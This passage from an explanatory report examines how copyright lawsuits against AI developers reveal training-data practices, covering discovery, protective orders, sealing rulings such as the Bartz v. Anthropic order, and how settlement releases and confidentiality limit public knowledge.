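# How private settlements with AI developers can close off public knowledge of training practices

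## How a lawsuit brings training practices to light, and what a settlement stops

Training data is the text, audio, images or other files that a developer uses to build an AI model. Since 2023, authors, newspapers and others have sued developers in US courts for copying their work into training data without permission. The plaintiffs mostly want money or licenses, but their suits are also one of the few ways outsiders have learned what a developer copied, how it got the copies and what its employees wrote about it at the time. Many suits end in a settlement, in which the plaintiffs give up their claims, usually in return for payment. How much a settlement keeps the public from learning depends on how far the suit had gone and what the parties signed, and in some cases it may be very little.

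### Why developers seldom disclose their training data

During training, a developer feeds the files through a model to adjust its weights, the internal numbers that determine its output. The law firm Sidley (2026) notes that a deployed model functions without the data that trained it. People who use a chatbot therefore can't look through the files. A user may occasionally get a model to repeat a passage from a novel, but the passage does not show whether the developer bought the book or took it from a pirate site.

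Few developers fill that gap themselves. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 companies on 100 indicators of openness. The average score was about 41, down from 58 a year earlier, and training data was among the subjects the companies disclosed least about. Part of the fall may be because the researchers rewrote the indicators and added companies such as xAI, which scored 14. But they also found companies withholding information they had once published. IBM scored 95, which suggests that companies choose to be this secretive and have no technical need to be.

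Developers give several reasons for withholding details of their training data. In its technical report on GPT-4, OpenAI withheld all detail of how it had constructed the dataset, citing "the competitive landscape and the safety implications" of large models, as quoted in IBM's *Data transparency*. xAI argues that its datasets are property. In December 2025 it sued to block AB 2013, a California law on training data, and called its datasets trade secrets that are "valuable precisely because they are not public", according to Bloomberg Government's *xAI Sues California Attorney General Over Training Data Law* (2025). The law requires only a "high-level summary" of details such as the datasets' sources or owners and their scale, according to LawAI, a legal research institute. In July 2026, with the case before the Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, the Knight First Amendment Institute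 filed a brief in favor of more openness, *xAI v. Bonta* (2026).

*Towards Best Practices for Open Datasets for LLM Training* describes the threat of litigation as a commonly cited reason that developers are disclosing less about their datasets. Lawsuits that bring out facts about training therefore also give developers a reason to publish less, which makes outsiders more dependent on lawsuits for information.

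### From complaint to judgment

A copyright suit opens with a complaint, a public document in which the plaintiffs set out what they believe the defendant did, though they are often guessing at this point. The defendant can ask the judge to dismiss the suit, arguing that the alleged conduct broke no law even if it happened. If some claim survives, the main source of new information is discovery, when each side must give the other relevant documents and data, including internal messages, and lawyers can question employees under oath.

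Rulings in early 2025 showed how far discovery can reach into a developer's files. In *Tremblay v. OpenAI*, a suit by authors in California, OpenAI had offered the plaintiffs' lawyers only the documents of 20,000 words or more from a GPT-4 training dataset named "English Colang". The plaintiffs objected that they could not find every infringement that way. On January 27 the court ordered OpenAI to produce the whole dataset, as the law firm Debevoise reported in *AI Discovery Battles Heat Up* (2025). In *Kadrey v. Meta*, another authors' suit, the court ordered Meta to produce further datasets that it had used for fine-tuning, the later rounds of training that adapt an existing model. The judge did not require Meta to produce the raw original data, because its size would have made that an undue burden.

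After discovery, either side can move for summary judgment, asking the judge to decide some or all of the case without a trial. The judge takes the facts as the other side presents them and considers whether the law still requires a ruling for the side that made the motion. If the parties disagree about facts that matter, the case goes to trial (Authors Guild, 2026). At trial, witnesses testify in open court and face cross-examination, a jury or judge decides whose account to believe, and the court enters a judgment, which the loser may appeal.

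The developers' main defense is fair use, the US doctrine that permits some copying without the owner's consent. Judges weigh four factors: the purpose of the use, the nature of the original work, how much of it the defendant took, and the effect on the market for it. Courts have not settled whether AI training qualifies. Cleary Gottlieb's *The Open Questions in US Generative AI Copyright Litigation* recounts that Meta won summary judgment in *Kadrey* in June 2025. In September 2026, the Third Circuit upheld a ruling against Ross Intelligence, a startup that had used Thomson Reuters' legal summaries to develop a search tool. Law360's *3rd Circ. Affirms Thomson Reuters' Westlaw AI Copyright Win* identifies this as the first appellate decision on the question. Whoever wins, the fair use defense helps public knowledge because the purpose and market factors give plaintiffs grounds to ask why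 a company wanted the books and what it expected to happen to book sales, as well as to request a list of files.

These lawsuits move slowly. The Authors Guild, a writers' organization, sued OpenAI in September 2023 together with a group of novelists and other writers, and The New York Times sued OpenAI and Microsoft that December. In April 2025 a dozen such cases went to a single judge in Manhattan, Sidney Stein, according to Hendrix's *Friends of the Court Flock to the OpenAI Copyright Fight* (2026). Discovery closed in the summer of 2026, and the parties moved for summary judgment on September 4. By November 24 the briefs were complete, but the court had not yet scheduled a hearing, according to the Authors Guild's *Fair Use Goes to the Judge* (2026). More than three years after the first complaint, no jury has heard any of the evidence.

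### Four levels of knowledge

When lawyers or journalists report that a fact "came out" in a lawsuit, they may mean any of four things: the opposing lawyers have seen it, a party has filed it under seal, anyone can read it on the public docket (the court's running file of a case), or a trial has tested it.

The opposing lawyers see by far the most discovery material, usually under a protective order, a court order that limits who may look at the material and what they may do with it. The most sensitive items often also have an inspection protocol, a set of agreed rules for examining them. In the Times case, the court let the newspaper's side study ChatGPT's source code only in a secure room with no internet connection.

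Very little of this material reaches the court. Under Rule 5(d) of the federal rules, lawyers must not file depositions and most other discovery papers until they use them in the case. Even then, the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Tennessee, in *Filing of Discovery Documents*, tells them to file only excerpts "directly germane to the matter under consideration". A company might hand over a million pages, of which only forty are attached to a motion and become part of the court record. The rest remain what a federal appeals court called "private documents", in a ruling quoted at length in RCFP's *Settlement records*, a guide from the Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press. Lawyers see material that is missing from the court record whether or not anyone settles, and this is the main reason for caution about blaming settlements for public ignorance.

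Sealing also limits what the public can learn from a lawsuit. It keeps all or part of a filed document out of public view, though the judge can still read the document and rely on it. In *Tremblay* the court sealed the size and technical specifications of English Colang, so the public learned the dataset's name but not how big it was.

A single paragraph of a court filing can be partly public and partly sealed. The public version of the authors' September brief, Authors Guild's *Memorandum of Law in Support of Motion for Partial Summary Judgment* (2026), states that an OpenAI employee downloaded books in October and November 2018 from Library Genesis, or LibGen, a shadow library (a website offering pirated copies of books). It also states that OpenAI called two of its book collections "Libgen1" and "Libgen2" internally, and changed the names to "Books1" and "Books2" when it published its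 paper on GPT-3. Redactions cover the number of books and the name of a second source from which, the authors argue, OpenAI took books unlawfully. PPC Land's *OpenAI and Microsoft ask judge to end 10.8 million article copyright case* (2026) reports that the news companies' and defendants' briefs also have redactions, which cover traffic figures, revenue comparisons and internal comments by executives.

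The material on the docket still presents one side's case. The authors' lawyers chose the documents in that brief and wrote the text around them to win. They write, for instance, that OpenAI "took steps to conceal" its piracy. The change of names is consistent with that, but a witness might offer another explanation under questioning. A judge can settle some points on paper when the parties do not really dispute them. For contested matters such as motive, a trial is the only stage at which both sides question live witnesses before a judge or jury decides.

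### Individual and class settlements

The parties can settle at any of these stages, and whether a judge has to approve depends on who is suing. An individual settlement, between a developer and one or more named plaintiffs, doesn't need a judge's approval. Under Rule 41 of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure, the suit ends when the parties file a short statement agreeing to dismiss it, signed by all parties who have appeared in the case. They don't have to file the settlement agreement itself. If they don't, it has "the identical status as any other private contract", in the appeals court's words, which the RCFP guide reproduces. The public may learn only that the case has ended. The agreement may become public if one party later asks a court to enforce it, because courts generally presume that the public may see an agreement on which a judge has to act.

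A class settlement binds a whole group of claimants, including people who never took part in the suit and may not have heard of it. To protect them, Rule 23(e) requires a judge to approve the settlement, and the parties must submit the terms to the court and defend them. In *Shane Group v. Blue Cross Blue Shield* (2016), the Sixth Circuit held that class members cannot take a meaningful part in the approval process unless they can review the basis for the settlement and the other documents in the court record. A federal court in South Carolina has held that a confidentiality provision in a court-approved settlement is "of no effect".

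A class settlement is much more open than a private one. The public can see the price, the terms and the papers that the lawyers file to justify them, but court approval does not by itself make unfiled discovery material public.

### Five ways a settlement can reduce knowledge

- Discovery stops. The developer owes the plaintiffs no more documents and its employees no longer have to testify. When Anthropic settled *Bartz v. Anthropic* with a class of authors in August 2025, about three months before trial, the two sides asked the court to pause discovery, as Nolan reported in *Anthropic’s settlement with authors may be the ‘first domino to fall’* (2025).
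- Claims end. The plaintiffs sign a release, a promise to give up defined legal claims for good, and can no longer take those claims to trial. Other claimants may carry on, as some record companies did in the cases against the music generators Udio and Suno.
- People fall silent. A confidentiality clause forbids the parties to disclose the terms, the evidence or both, so that even a plaintiff who would like to talk risks a suit for breach of contract.
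- Evidence disappears. The plaintiffs' lawyers may have to return or destroy their copies. The developer may also become free to delete its own, unless another suit or a legal duty obliges it to keep them.
- Sealed filings stay sealed. Once the parties have made peace, neither has much reason to ask the judge to open the file, and the job falls to outsiders such as newspapers, who must first ask the court for permission to intervene.

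How much these effects matter depends on the case. A settlement in the first year of a suit prevents a great deal of discovery, while one reached after discovery has closed prevents almost none. Destroying discovery material matters most when the plaintiffs' lawyers have seen a lot of it but filed little with the court. One plaintiff's release may hardly matter if a hundred others have the same claim, the same evidence and the money to continue.

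### The comparison with no settlement

The effect of a settlement on public knowledge depends on what the public would have learned had the case not settled. That would rarely have included executives' testimony at a full public trial, because very few cases get that far. In the year to September 30, 2025, federal district courts closed 407,379 civil cases, of which 1,681 (0.4 percent) reached trial, according to U.S. Courts' *Table C-4*. For copyright cases, the figure was 21 of 7,835 (0.3 percent). One large category of personal injury suits, with 162,125 cases and 115 trials, lowers the overall rate, but without it the share is still only about 0.6 percent. Trials were already uncommon in 1990, at 4.3 percent of cases, and the share had fallen to 1.1 percent by 2015, according to U.S. Courts' *Table 4.10*.

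These rates are not the odds for any particular AI case. The copyright total gives a small dispute over a photograph the same weight as a lawsuit between a newspaper and a company preparing to go public at over $1 trillion, and more than 3,300 of those copyright suits closed without any action by the court. A large AI case with well-funded lawyers on both sides is probably more likely than most to reach trial. Even so, comparing a settlement with a trial overstates what the public loses, because in many cases the realistic alternative is partly redacted summary judgment briefs and a ruling on them.

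If OpenAI and the authors suing it had settled in August 2026, after discovery closed and before anyone moved for summary judgment, the authors' lawyers would have known everything they know now. The public would not have seen the September briefs, with whatever new information they contained, or the ruling still to come. It would still have known something about LibGen, because the *Tremblay* plaintiffs had told the court by January 2025, in a discovery dispute, that OpenAI had handed over two datasets named LibGen 1 and 2. A settlement before that dispute would have kept more from the public. The public would have learned even less if OpenAI had persuaded a judge to dismiss the cases before any discovery, without a settlement.

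## Protective orders and sealing: who sees the evidence while a case is alive

Judges control access to the evidence at two points. Early in a case, usually before the other side has seen the documents, a judge signs a protective order covering whatever the parties will exchange in discovery. Later, when a lawyer attaches one of those documents to a filing, a judge decides whether the public may read it. The rules favor openness much more at this later stage.

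### How a training dataset moves through discovery

Without a protective order, plaintiffs could show most discovery material to a newspaper. The music publishers suing Anthropic, the developer of the Claude chatbot, cite a 1999 appeals court ruling to that effect in Concord Music Group's *Plaintiffs' Opposition to Anthropic's Declaration in Support of Sealing* (2025). Developers therefore ask for an order, and plaintiffs tend to agree because a fight over secrecy would delay their access to the documents.

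In the authors' suits against OpenAI and Microsoft, the US District Court for the Southern District of New York's *Proposed Modified Stipulated Protective Order* (2025) lets the party that produces a document choose its label. All sides asked for the order, and Magistrate Judge Ona Wang signed it in March 2025. The mildest label is "Confidential". "Attorneys' eyes only" is for extremely sensitive material whose disclosure to another party would create "a substantial risk of serious harm", and source code has its own label. A judge checks a label only if the other side objects and the two cannot agree.

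The "attorneys' eyes only" label keeps documents from the plaintiffs. John Grisham and George R.R. Martin are suing OpenAI, but normally only their lawyers, their experts and the court's staff may read what OpenAI has marked this way. Contracts with third parties can have a stricter label that excludes even a plaintiff's in-house lawyers. Nobody may use the protected material outside the case, so the lawyers cannot pass it to a researcher or to authors who are suing a different company.

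The authors' lawyers must also vet experts before showing them the most sensitive material, checking that they have never worked for OpenAI or a competitor, or consulted for a competitor. The order defines a competitor as any company that develops AI products to sell or offer to the public, which covers many of the people who know most about training. The lawyers can still propose such a person, but they must give OpenAI the name and ten days to ask the judge to intervene. In *Andersen v. Stability AI*, a suit by visual artists, a magistrate judge barred the artists from showing highly confidential material to their chosen expert, the computer scientist Ben Zhao, whose analysis the *Bartz* authors also used. The district judge's *Order Denying Relief from Pretrial Order of Magistrate Judge* (US District Court for the Northern District of California, 2025) let the ban stand.

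For training data, the parties usually add an inspection protocol. The US District Court for the Southern District of New York's *Stipulation and Order re: Training Data Inspection Protocol* (2025) sets out one that several news organizations and Microsoft agreed on in March 2025. It covers data for post-training OpenAI's models, which means refining them after the main round of training. The plaintiffs' lawyers must give five days' notice of a visit and name each new visitor in advance. Visitors show photo identification, sign a log and leave their phones, cameras and drives outside. They work in a locked room, on a secured laptop that holds the data and tools for searching it. They can ask Microsoft to install other software, and with notice they can leave a program running on the data for days. Microsoft's representatives may watch from outside the room to make sure no one copies anything.

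Visitors type their notes on a separate computer. They may record file names and statistics, such as how many times an article turned up, but may not copy the training data. If they need an excerpt for a court filing or an expert's report, they save it in a folder named "Print Request", and Microsoft has seven business days to send the pages or object. OpenAI accepted similar rules for the authors suing it in California. They could examine its datasets at its San Francisco office on a computer with no internet connection, according to Advanced Television's *OpenAI has to open training data* (2024).

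The lawyers leave the inspection room with notes, counts and a few excerpts, but the dataset stays with the developer. Anyone who later doubts the counts can repeat the search only if the developer agrees or a court orders it.

When the authors' cases against OpenAI end, everyone who received protected material will have 60 days to return or destroy it and certify in writing that they have done so. Lawyers may keep archive copies of court papers, transcripts, exhibits, expert reports and their own work, but the duty of confidentiality continues until the producing party or a court lifts it. The 60 days start when the parties dismiss all claims or, if the case goes to judgment, when the last appeal is over. Recipients would therefore have to return or destroy the material after a trial too, though a settlement brings the deadline forward.

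Restricting public access to evidence helps plaintiffs see more of it. In November 2025 Judge Wang ordered OpenAI to give newspapers 20 million anonymized ChatGPT logs. OpenAI had objected on privacy grounds but failed to explain the risk given the protective order, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI to Produce 20 Million ChatGPT User Logs in Copyright Suit* (2025). The order to produce English Colang in *Tremblay* also included an instruction to file an updated security protocol, Debevoise noted. A judge who could not keep such material confidential would probably order companies to produce less of it.

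Companies label their own documents, so they can easily restrict access to them more than necessary. The publishers in *Concord v. Anthropic*, a case about song lyrics, quote Magistrate Judge Susan van Keulen as saying at a hearing that "there clearly is an issue" of over-designation. In her *Order on Joint Discovery Submissions* (2025), she made Anthropic lower the confidentiality level of many items but let it keep some usage figures and training data at attorneys' eyes only. That October, she refused to lift confidentiality from text that Anthropic had taken from shadow libraries, according to MLex's *Anthropic can keep shadow library text classified, US judge orders* (2025). The publishers had pointed out that the text came from public databases of pirated books, but she found they had not answered Anthropic's concerns about confidentiality.

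### The tests for sealing

Once a lawyer files a document in court, its confidentiality label no longer determines who may read it. In the cases that authors brought against OpenAI, the protective order creates no presumption that the court will seal labeled material. The company must explain within five business days why the court should seal it.

California's federal courts follow the Ninth Circuit, which has two tests for sealing court filings. If a filing is "more than tangentially related to the merits" (who should win the case), the party that wants it sealed must show "compelling reasons" that outweigh a strong presumption of public access. A trade secret can be such a reason. If the filing concerns something else, such as a discovery dispute, "good cause" is enough. The Ninth Circuit has written that under this second test the private interests of the litigants are "the only weights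 on the scale", so the public's interest in the document does not count.

Judge van Keulen of the US District Court for the Northern District of California applied the good cause test in May 2025, in *Sealing Order Relating to Discovery Disputes* (2025). During a discovery dispute, the publishers had named two datasets that Anthropic used to train Claude, and Anthropic wanted the names sealed. The publishers replied that both datasets were well known and that Anthropic's competitors commonly used them. Van Keulen sealed the names, reasoning that Anthropic had never publicly said it used either dataset and that its rivals' disclosures about their own products did not change that. She left open whether the names could stay sealed under the compelling reasons test.

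The choice of test also affected how Van Keulen treated the age of the information. The publishers argued that figures on Claude's usage were 13 or 19 months old and no longer worth protecting. She replied that the case law they relied on concerned the compelling reasons test, and she sealed the detailed figures. She refused to seal a few isolated numbers because Anthropic had published similar ones.

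New York's federal courts follow the Second Circuit, which uses a sliding scale. A judge first decides whether the filing is a "judicial document", one that could reasonably influence a ruling. If it is, the public has a presumptive right to read it, and the judge weighs that right against privacy and other interests. The presumption is strong for motions that could decide the case, such as summary judgment, and weaker but still "substantial" for discovery motions, as the appeals court restated in *Giuffre v. Maxwell* (2025).

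Two rulings in the newspapers' suits against OpenAI show how much discretion this leaves judges. In January 2025 the court sealed figures on ChatGPT usage in a dispute about which user logs OpenAI had to preserve. According to van Keulen, the court relied on a "low presumption" of access, the parties' own confidentiality labels, and companies' normal practice of keeping such information private. On July 1, in another dispute about preservation, Judge Wang refused to seal filings that OpenAI said contained "proprietary information" about its technology and "highly sensitive technological markers". The filings included information about how OpenAI trained ChatGPT, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Can't Shield 'Sensitive' Files From Public Eye in IP Suit* (2025). She also denied the newspapers' request for sealing. A weak presumption of access makes it easier for a developer to keep a filing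 secret, but does not guarantee that the court will seal it.

### The *Bartz* sealing order

The most detailed ruling on the secrecy of training data came in *Bartz*. In spring 2025 the authors and Anthropic filed motions on fair use and on whether the suit could proceed as a class action, with hundreds of redactions in the briefs, declarations and exhibits. Judge William Alsup of the US District Court for the Northern District of California denied every sealing request then pending, but the parties persuaded him to give them a second chance to narrow their redactions. He took inactive status at the end of the year, as he had announced in *Judge's Memorandum Regarding Petitions for Fees and Costs, and Order* (2025). His successor, Araceli Martínez-Olguín, ruled on the narrowed requests on January 15, 2026, in *Order on Sealing and Other Pending Motions* (2026).

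She wrote that "an epidemic of oversealing plagued both sides". For filings on the merits, she applied the compelling reasons test to each redaction, considering how much the passage mattered to the dispute and how much a competitor could still gain from it.

Anthropic had redacted the total number of words in its training data from its brief on fair use. Judge Martínez-Olguín refused to seal the number, writing, "Is this 10? Is this 10 gazillion? It matters to the analysis." Anthropic had argued in part that no workable market existed for licensing the books it needed, and she concluded that this argument made no sense to a reader who could not see the amounts. The number was also out of date by then. She refused for similar reasons to seal old computing costs and user counts. She also unsealed much of an internal memo that was more than two years old, written when Anthropic's data team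 had four people. She noted that this was a long time in an industry that "touts itself as flying at warp speed".

She also refused to seal an employee's statement that books are better training material than text from the web. The value of books was central to the case, and she doubted that disclosing the statement could harm Anthropic at all. Anthropic also wanted to seal a statement in one brief that math and science books improve a model's coding, but she made it public. The same brief's statement that fiction improves a model's prose was already public.

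A declaration by Jared Kaplan, a co-founder of Anthropic, included a chart of the sources of Claude 1's training data, measured in tokens (words or pieces of words). Judge Martínez-Olguín found that this breakdown had "obvious competitive import" even if later models used a different mix. But the share that came from books was relevant to fair use, so she made the column of percentages and the labels "Books" and "Academic" public and kept the rest redacted. She sealed two other charts completely.

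When filings gave the number of books Anthropic had bought and scanned, she usually sealed the numerals but left the units public, so readers can see that the figure is in the millions but not how many millions. She kept exact counts for particular datasets sealed because they went beyond what the public needed to understand the case. She did not seal the quantities in one scanning proposal, which were old and less useful to a rival without the prices.

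She was harshest when she suspected another motive for a redaction. She wrote that some redactions in one internal study seemed "to have no purpose but to obscure the strength" of arguments against Anthropic. Anthropic had redacted a document on plans for acquiring data so heavily that she unsealed everything except the numbers. She wrote that it had already had one chance to be precise, then "it had a second chance, and it blew them both". She still granted many of its requests, including those covering book prices, computer code, most file paths and a family photo in a set of company slides. She also granted only part of the authors' request to seal the sums in their book contracts, letting them hide just the leading digits so that the public can see whether a deal was worth thousands or millions.

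### What the opened filings added

Counsel had to refile the documents in public form by noon on January 21. Martínez-Olguín asked them not to file everything at once, so that interested class members would have "some shot at ever finding and reading them". The Washington Post went through the filings, and other outlets repeated its findings.

The documents describe Project Panama, Anthropic's plan "to destructively scan all the books in the world", which meant buying books, cutting off the bindings and scanning the pages. *Newly Released Documents Shed Light on Anthropic's Plan to Scan Every Book* (Hershberger, 2026) reports that Anthropic estimated that about 130 million unique books exist. Landymore's *Anthropic Knew the Public Would Be Disgusted* quotes, from the Post, a sentence in a 2024 internal planning document: "We don't want it to be known that we are working on this". A co-founder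 explained in another document that books would teach models "how to write well" instead of "low quality internet speak".

Literary Hub's *Anthropic didn't want us to know* reports that Anthropic spent tens of millions of dollars on used books. It also quotes a proposal in which the company looked for a vendor to scan between 500,000 and two million books in six months. This is probably the proposal in which Martínez-Olguín had unsealed the quantities and a sentence beginning "Anthropic is seeking".

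Much of the story was public before the January filings. Court records had shown in summer 2025 that Anthropic bought millions of books, scanned them and threw them away (Fortune, 2026). Alsup had also quoted internal messages in his rulings while the sealing requests were still pending. The US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Fair Use* quotes the chief executive, Dario Amodei, on wanting to avoid a "legal/practice/business slog" over buying books. The court's *Order on Class Certification* reports that Anthropic's models took a "performance hit" once it stopped training on pirated copies. The January filings revealed how ambitious the scanning plan was, why Anthropic valued books so highly, and that it wanted to keep the project quiet. A judge can make evidence public by quoting it in an opinion, but readers then see only the lines the judge needed.

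### Sealing after a settlement

The parties in *Bartz* were no longer litigating fair use by the time of the January order. They had filed their $1.5 billion *Class Action Settlement Agreement* (2025) on September 5. The case was still open because the US District Court for the Northern District of California did not approve the settlement until July 2026, in its *Order on Final Approval* (2026). Martínez-Olguín therefore still had the sealing requests before her, and the parties still had to obey her order to refile.

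Suppose instead that Anthropic had settled privately with the three authors who sued, before the court ruled on the sealing requests. The court would then have had no obvious occasion to rule on them. The parties would have lost interest in a ruling just when it mattered most, and they would have had no duty to refile anything. The redacted versions would have remained the only public ones until an outsider asked for more.

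The settlement did limit what Martínez-Olguín opened. She granted all the remaining requests to seal filings about discovery disputes, "subject to reconsideration should the settlement fall apart". The settlement held, so she had no occasion to reconsider. She also thought the public would gain little from the older filings, since the material most important to the court's main rulings was already open. Some newer filings raised new issues, but these had too little to do with the merits for the stricter test to apply. A trial might have brought those issues into the main dispute.

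In the Second Circuit, a settlement does not cancel the public's right to see what the parties have already filed. Virginia Giuffre, a victim of the sex trafficker Jeffrey Epstein, sued his associate Ghislaine Maxwell for defamation in 2015. The judge granted all future sealing requests in advance, and nearly a fifth of the docket was under seal when the parties settled in May 2017. The Miami Herald asked to open the file in 2018, and another judge then spent several years reviewing hundreds of documents. That judge refused to treat motions that were still undecided when the case settled as judicial documents. In July 2025 the Second Circuit reversed that part of the ruling. It held that a motion becomes a judicial document when a party files it and remains one even if the case settles before the court decides the motion.

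If OpenAI settled with the authors tomorrow, the redacted parts of the September 2026 briefs would still carry a strong presumption of access because they concern summary judgment, but enforcing that presumption could take years. In *Giuffre*, a newspaper with lawyers needed two major appeals and more than seven years, and the appeals court still sent some documents back for further review.

### How strong is the trade-secret argument?

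In April 2025, Anthropic asked Judge Alsup to redact parts of a hearing transcript that revealed the names, sources and contents of its datasets. It argued that its approach to acquiring data was one of its most "closely guarded trade secrets" and that disclosure would harm it competitively (Anthropic, 2025).

This argument is convincing for some kinds of information. A developer may have to spend money and computing time training models with and without a source to find out how much it helps. A rival that could read the results would save both and also learn what not to try, which lawyers call negative know-how. Martínez-Olguín mentioned negative know-how when she sealed most of the breakdown of Claude 1's data. She also sealed an expert's estimate of how much computing power using books had saved. Prices deserve protection because a bookseller who knew what Anthropic had paid elsewhere,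 or how much it was willing to pay, could ask for more.

The argument weakens as the information ages, and it is weaker still when rivals already have it. It is hard to see what a competitor would gain from learning that Claude's training data included two collections that other developers commonly use, although Van Keulen was right that a competitor's use of a dataset does not prove that Anthropic used it. Martínez-Olguín raised this problem when she refused to seal a declaration by one of Anthropic's experts. She doubted that "competitors would be confounded by these redactions" and thought that "only the lay reader" would be.

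Disclosing the names of its sources can also hurt a developer in a way unrelated to competition, because an author who learns that a company downloaded LibGen has grounds to sue. The $1.5 billion that Anthropic agreed to pay was for copying pirated books, and it would have owed that money whether or not any rival learned which sites it had used. A developer may sincerely consider a list of sources a trade secret and also have good reason to fear that copyright owners would use it to sue. A judge who sees only a general claim of competitive harm cannot easily tell which concern is behind it, which is why the Northern District of California requires a party to specify the injury that would follow from each disclosure.

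The argument is therefore strongest for amounts, proportions, prices and test results, and weakest for where the data came from and how the company got it. The *Bartz* order roughly follows this distinction, and it let the public learn most of what the authors were complaining about. But a researcher would need the numbers that are still sealed to know how much each source contributed to Claude. File counts are also in dispute in the cases against Udio and Suno.

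## What a settlement agreement takes away: claims, speech and evidence

Clauses in a settlement agreement can limit what anyone finds out later by restricting who may demand documents, who may talk, or what evidence survives. Outsiders seldom see these clauses in a private settlement, but those in *Bartz v. Anthropic*, a class settlement, are public.

### How *Bartz v. Anthropic* ended

In August 2024 the authors Andrea Bartz, Charles Graeber and Kirk Wallace Johnson sued Anthropic for copying their books. *Complaint and Demand for Jury Trial* (2026), from a lawsuit against Anthropic by the music publishers Sony Music Publishing and Warner Chappell, collects the court's main findings. In June 2021 Ben Mann, a co-founder of Anthropic, used the file-sharing system BitTorrent to download at least five million pirated books from LibGen. A second shadow library, Pirate Library Mirror (PiLiMi),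 appeared in July 2022. Anthropic's engineers compared the library's seven million books with the copies they already had and downloaded the two million they lacked.

In June 2025, Judge William Alsup held that training models on three authors' books was fair use, as was scanning print books that Anthropic had bought. He also held that, on the evidence then before him, downloading millions of books from pirate sites and keeping them in a central library was not fair use. In July he allowed the authors to pursue the piracy claim for a class of copyright owners, and a jury was due to hear it in December. Alsup explained in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Memorandum Opinion on Preliminary Approval of Class Action Settlement* (2025) that the jury could have awarded from $200 to $150,000 per book, or nothing.

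The two sides signed a term sheet on August 25, 2025, and the full agreement on September 5. Anthropic promised $1.5 billion, about $3,000 per book before lawyers' fees and costs. By then the parties had taken dozens of depositions and exchanged terabytes of data and hundreds of thousands of pages. Discovery was due to close that month, so the settlement stopped very little of it.

The settlement did stop a dispute over attorney-client privilege that Alsup was about to decide. Mann had testified that he discussed the legality of the LibGen download with Anthropic's lawyers, but he would not say under oath whether it was "exactly lawful or not". A ruling for the authors might have revealed what the lawyers told him, at least to the other side.

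Alsup's successor, Judge Araceli Martínez-Olguín, approved the settlement on July 20, 2026. According to the court's *Order Granting Final Approval of Class Action Settlement* (2026), copyright owners had claimed 91.3 percent of the listed books by April and validly withdrawn 1,802 of them. No class member appealed in time, according to a September *Status Report* (2026). The only appeals came from law firms that had received no share of the fees.

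Two of those firms, Edelson and Oppenheim + Zebrak, said they would focus on fees but worded their notice as an appeal of the whole judgment, according to Cader's *Attorneys In Anthropic Settlement File Appeal Over Fee-Sharing* (2026). The wording could matter because the class members' promises take effect only after all appeals end, other than appeals solely about fees. *Publishers' Coordination Counsel files notice of appeal of fee award* (2026), a post on the legal blog Chat GPT Is Eating the World, concluded that this appeal would not delay payment. The settlement's administrator seems to agree, since the Anthropic Copyright Settlement Website announced in November that first payments would go out the week of November 23, and the agreement allows no payments to class members until their promises take effect.

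### What the release covers

Releases differ in the claims, works, dates and people they cover. The *Class Action Settlement Agreement* sets fairly tight limits on all four. The table mentions Books3, a collection of 196,640 pirated books that Mann downloaded in early 2021.

| | What class members gave up | What remains open |
|---|---|---|
| Claims | Past downloading, scanning, keeping and using of books, including for training and research | Claims based on what a model outputs |
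| Works | 482,460 books on a "Works List" | All other books, including unlisted ones in Books3 or among Anthropic's scans |
| Dates | Conduct up to August 25, 2025 | Later conduct |
| Who can no longer sue | Owners of listed books, including those who never responded | Owners who withdrew their books in time |
| Whom they can no longer sue | Anthropic, its subsidiaries, and their principals, employees and representatives | Everyone else, including other developers |

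The authors' lawyers and experts built the Works List from the files that Anthropic had downloaded from the two pirate sites. They compared these files with copyright records and databases of ISBNs, the numbers that identify published books, according to the court's *Notice of $1.5 Billion Proposed Class Action Settlement*. A book qualified only if it had an ISBN or Amazon's equivalent and its owner had registered the copyright in time. These requirements help explain why Anthropic downloaded more than seven million copies but settled over fewer than half a million books. Alsup wanted a definitive list so that a later court could tell whether an owner had given up a claim. Owners of unlisted books keep their claims even if the books appear to meet every criterion.

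The list also added a little to public knowledge. The administrator will not publish it, but people can look up a title on the settlement website. For the purposes of the settlement, Anthropic has accepted that it downloaded every listed book.

Owners who ignored the notice also lost their claims. They receive no money unless someone else with rights in the same book filed a claim. Two class members objected that the notice period was too short, partly because some filings had stayed sealed until January 21, 2026. The final deadline for withdrawing a book was February 9, so authors had 19 days to read the unsealed filings. Under the original deadline of January 7, they would have had to decide before those filings were unsealed. Martínez-Olguín overruled the objection because the court's earlier rulings had given class members "ample factual basis" for a decision.

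The release does not permit Anthropic to train on the listed books in future, so the owner can sue if Anthropic copies one of them for a new model. In 2011 a federal judge rejected a settlement between authors and Google over scanned books, partly because it would have released future claims (Authors Guild, *Court Grants Final Approval of $1.5 Billion Anthropic Copyright Settlement*, 2026). Parties to a private settlement can agree on much wider terms.

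### Unknown claims and the loss of discovery

The widest kind of release is a general release, in which one party gives up every claim it has against the other, including claims unrelated to the lawsuit. Under section 1542 of California's Civil Code, a general release does not cover claims that the person signing did not know of or suspect at the time, if knowing of them would have materially affected the settlement. The person can waive that protection, and defendants routinely ask for a waiver.

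*Bartz* combines a narrow release with such a waiver. Under the agreement, the release is "not intended to be a general release", but class members give up all claims within its scope, "known or unknown, suspected or unsuspected". Suppose documents surfaced in 2028 showing that Anthropic had used a listed novel in a secret experiment in 2023. The novelist could not sue over that use, because the release covers past research as well as past training. If the documents showed that Anthropic had also scanned an unlisted novel of hers, she could sue over that book, provided she was still within the time limit for copyright claims.

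A private settlement could combine a general release with a waiver of unknown claims. A newspaper that signed one early in a case might give up claims about datasets and models it had never heard of. If an employee of the developer later revealed them, the newspaper could report the news but not sue over it. Such a waiver therefore harms plaintiffs most when they settle before discovery, because they know least at that stage.

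Giving up a claim also means giving up the power to demand documents about it. Federal courts generally allow discovery only in a pending suit, and only if it bears on a claim or defense in that suit. An author on the Works List can still ask the court to enforce the settlement, and a judge might then order Anthropic to show that it has kept its promises. But she can't use the settled claim to find out what else the company did with her book before August 2025.

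The class's lawyers know far more than the authors do, and the agreement limits what the lawyers may do for others. The lawyers promised not to encourage class members to withdraw or object. They also stated that they had not recruited other lawyers to bring similar suits against Anthropic or shared confidential information for that purpose. Neither provision prevents them from suing Anthropic again for a different client. The parties noted that Oppenheim + Zebrak, which advised on publishers' interests in *Bartz*, might continue its case against Anthropic for the music publisher Concord.

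### The music publishers' suits

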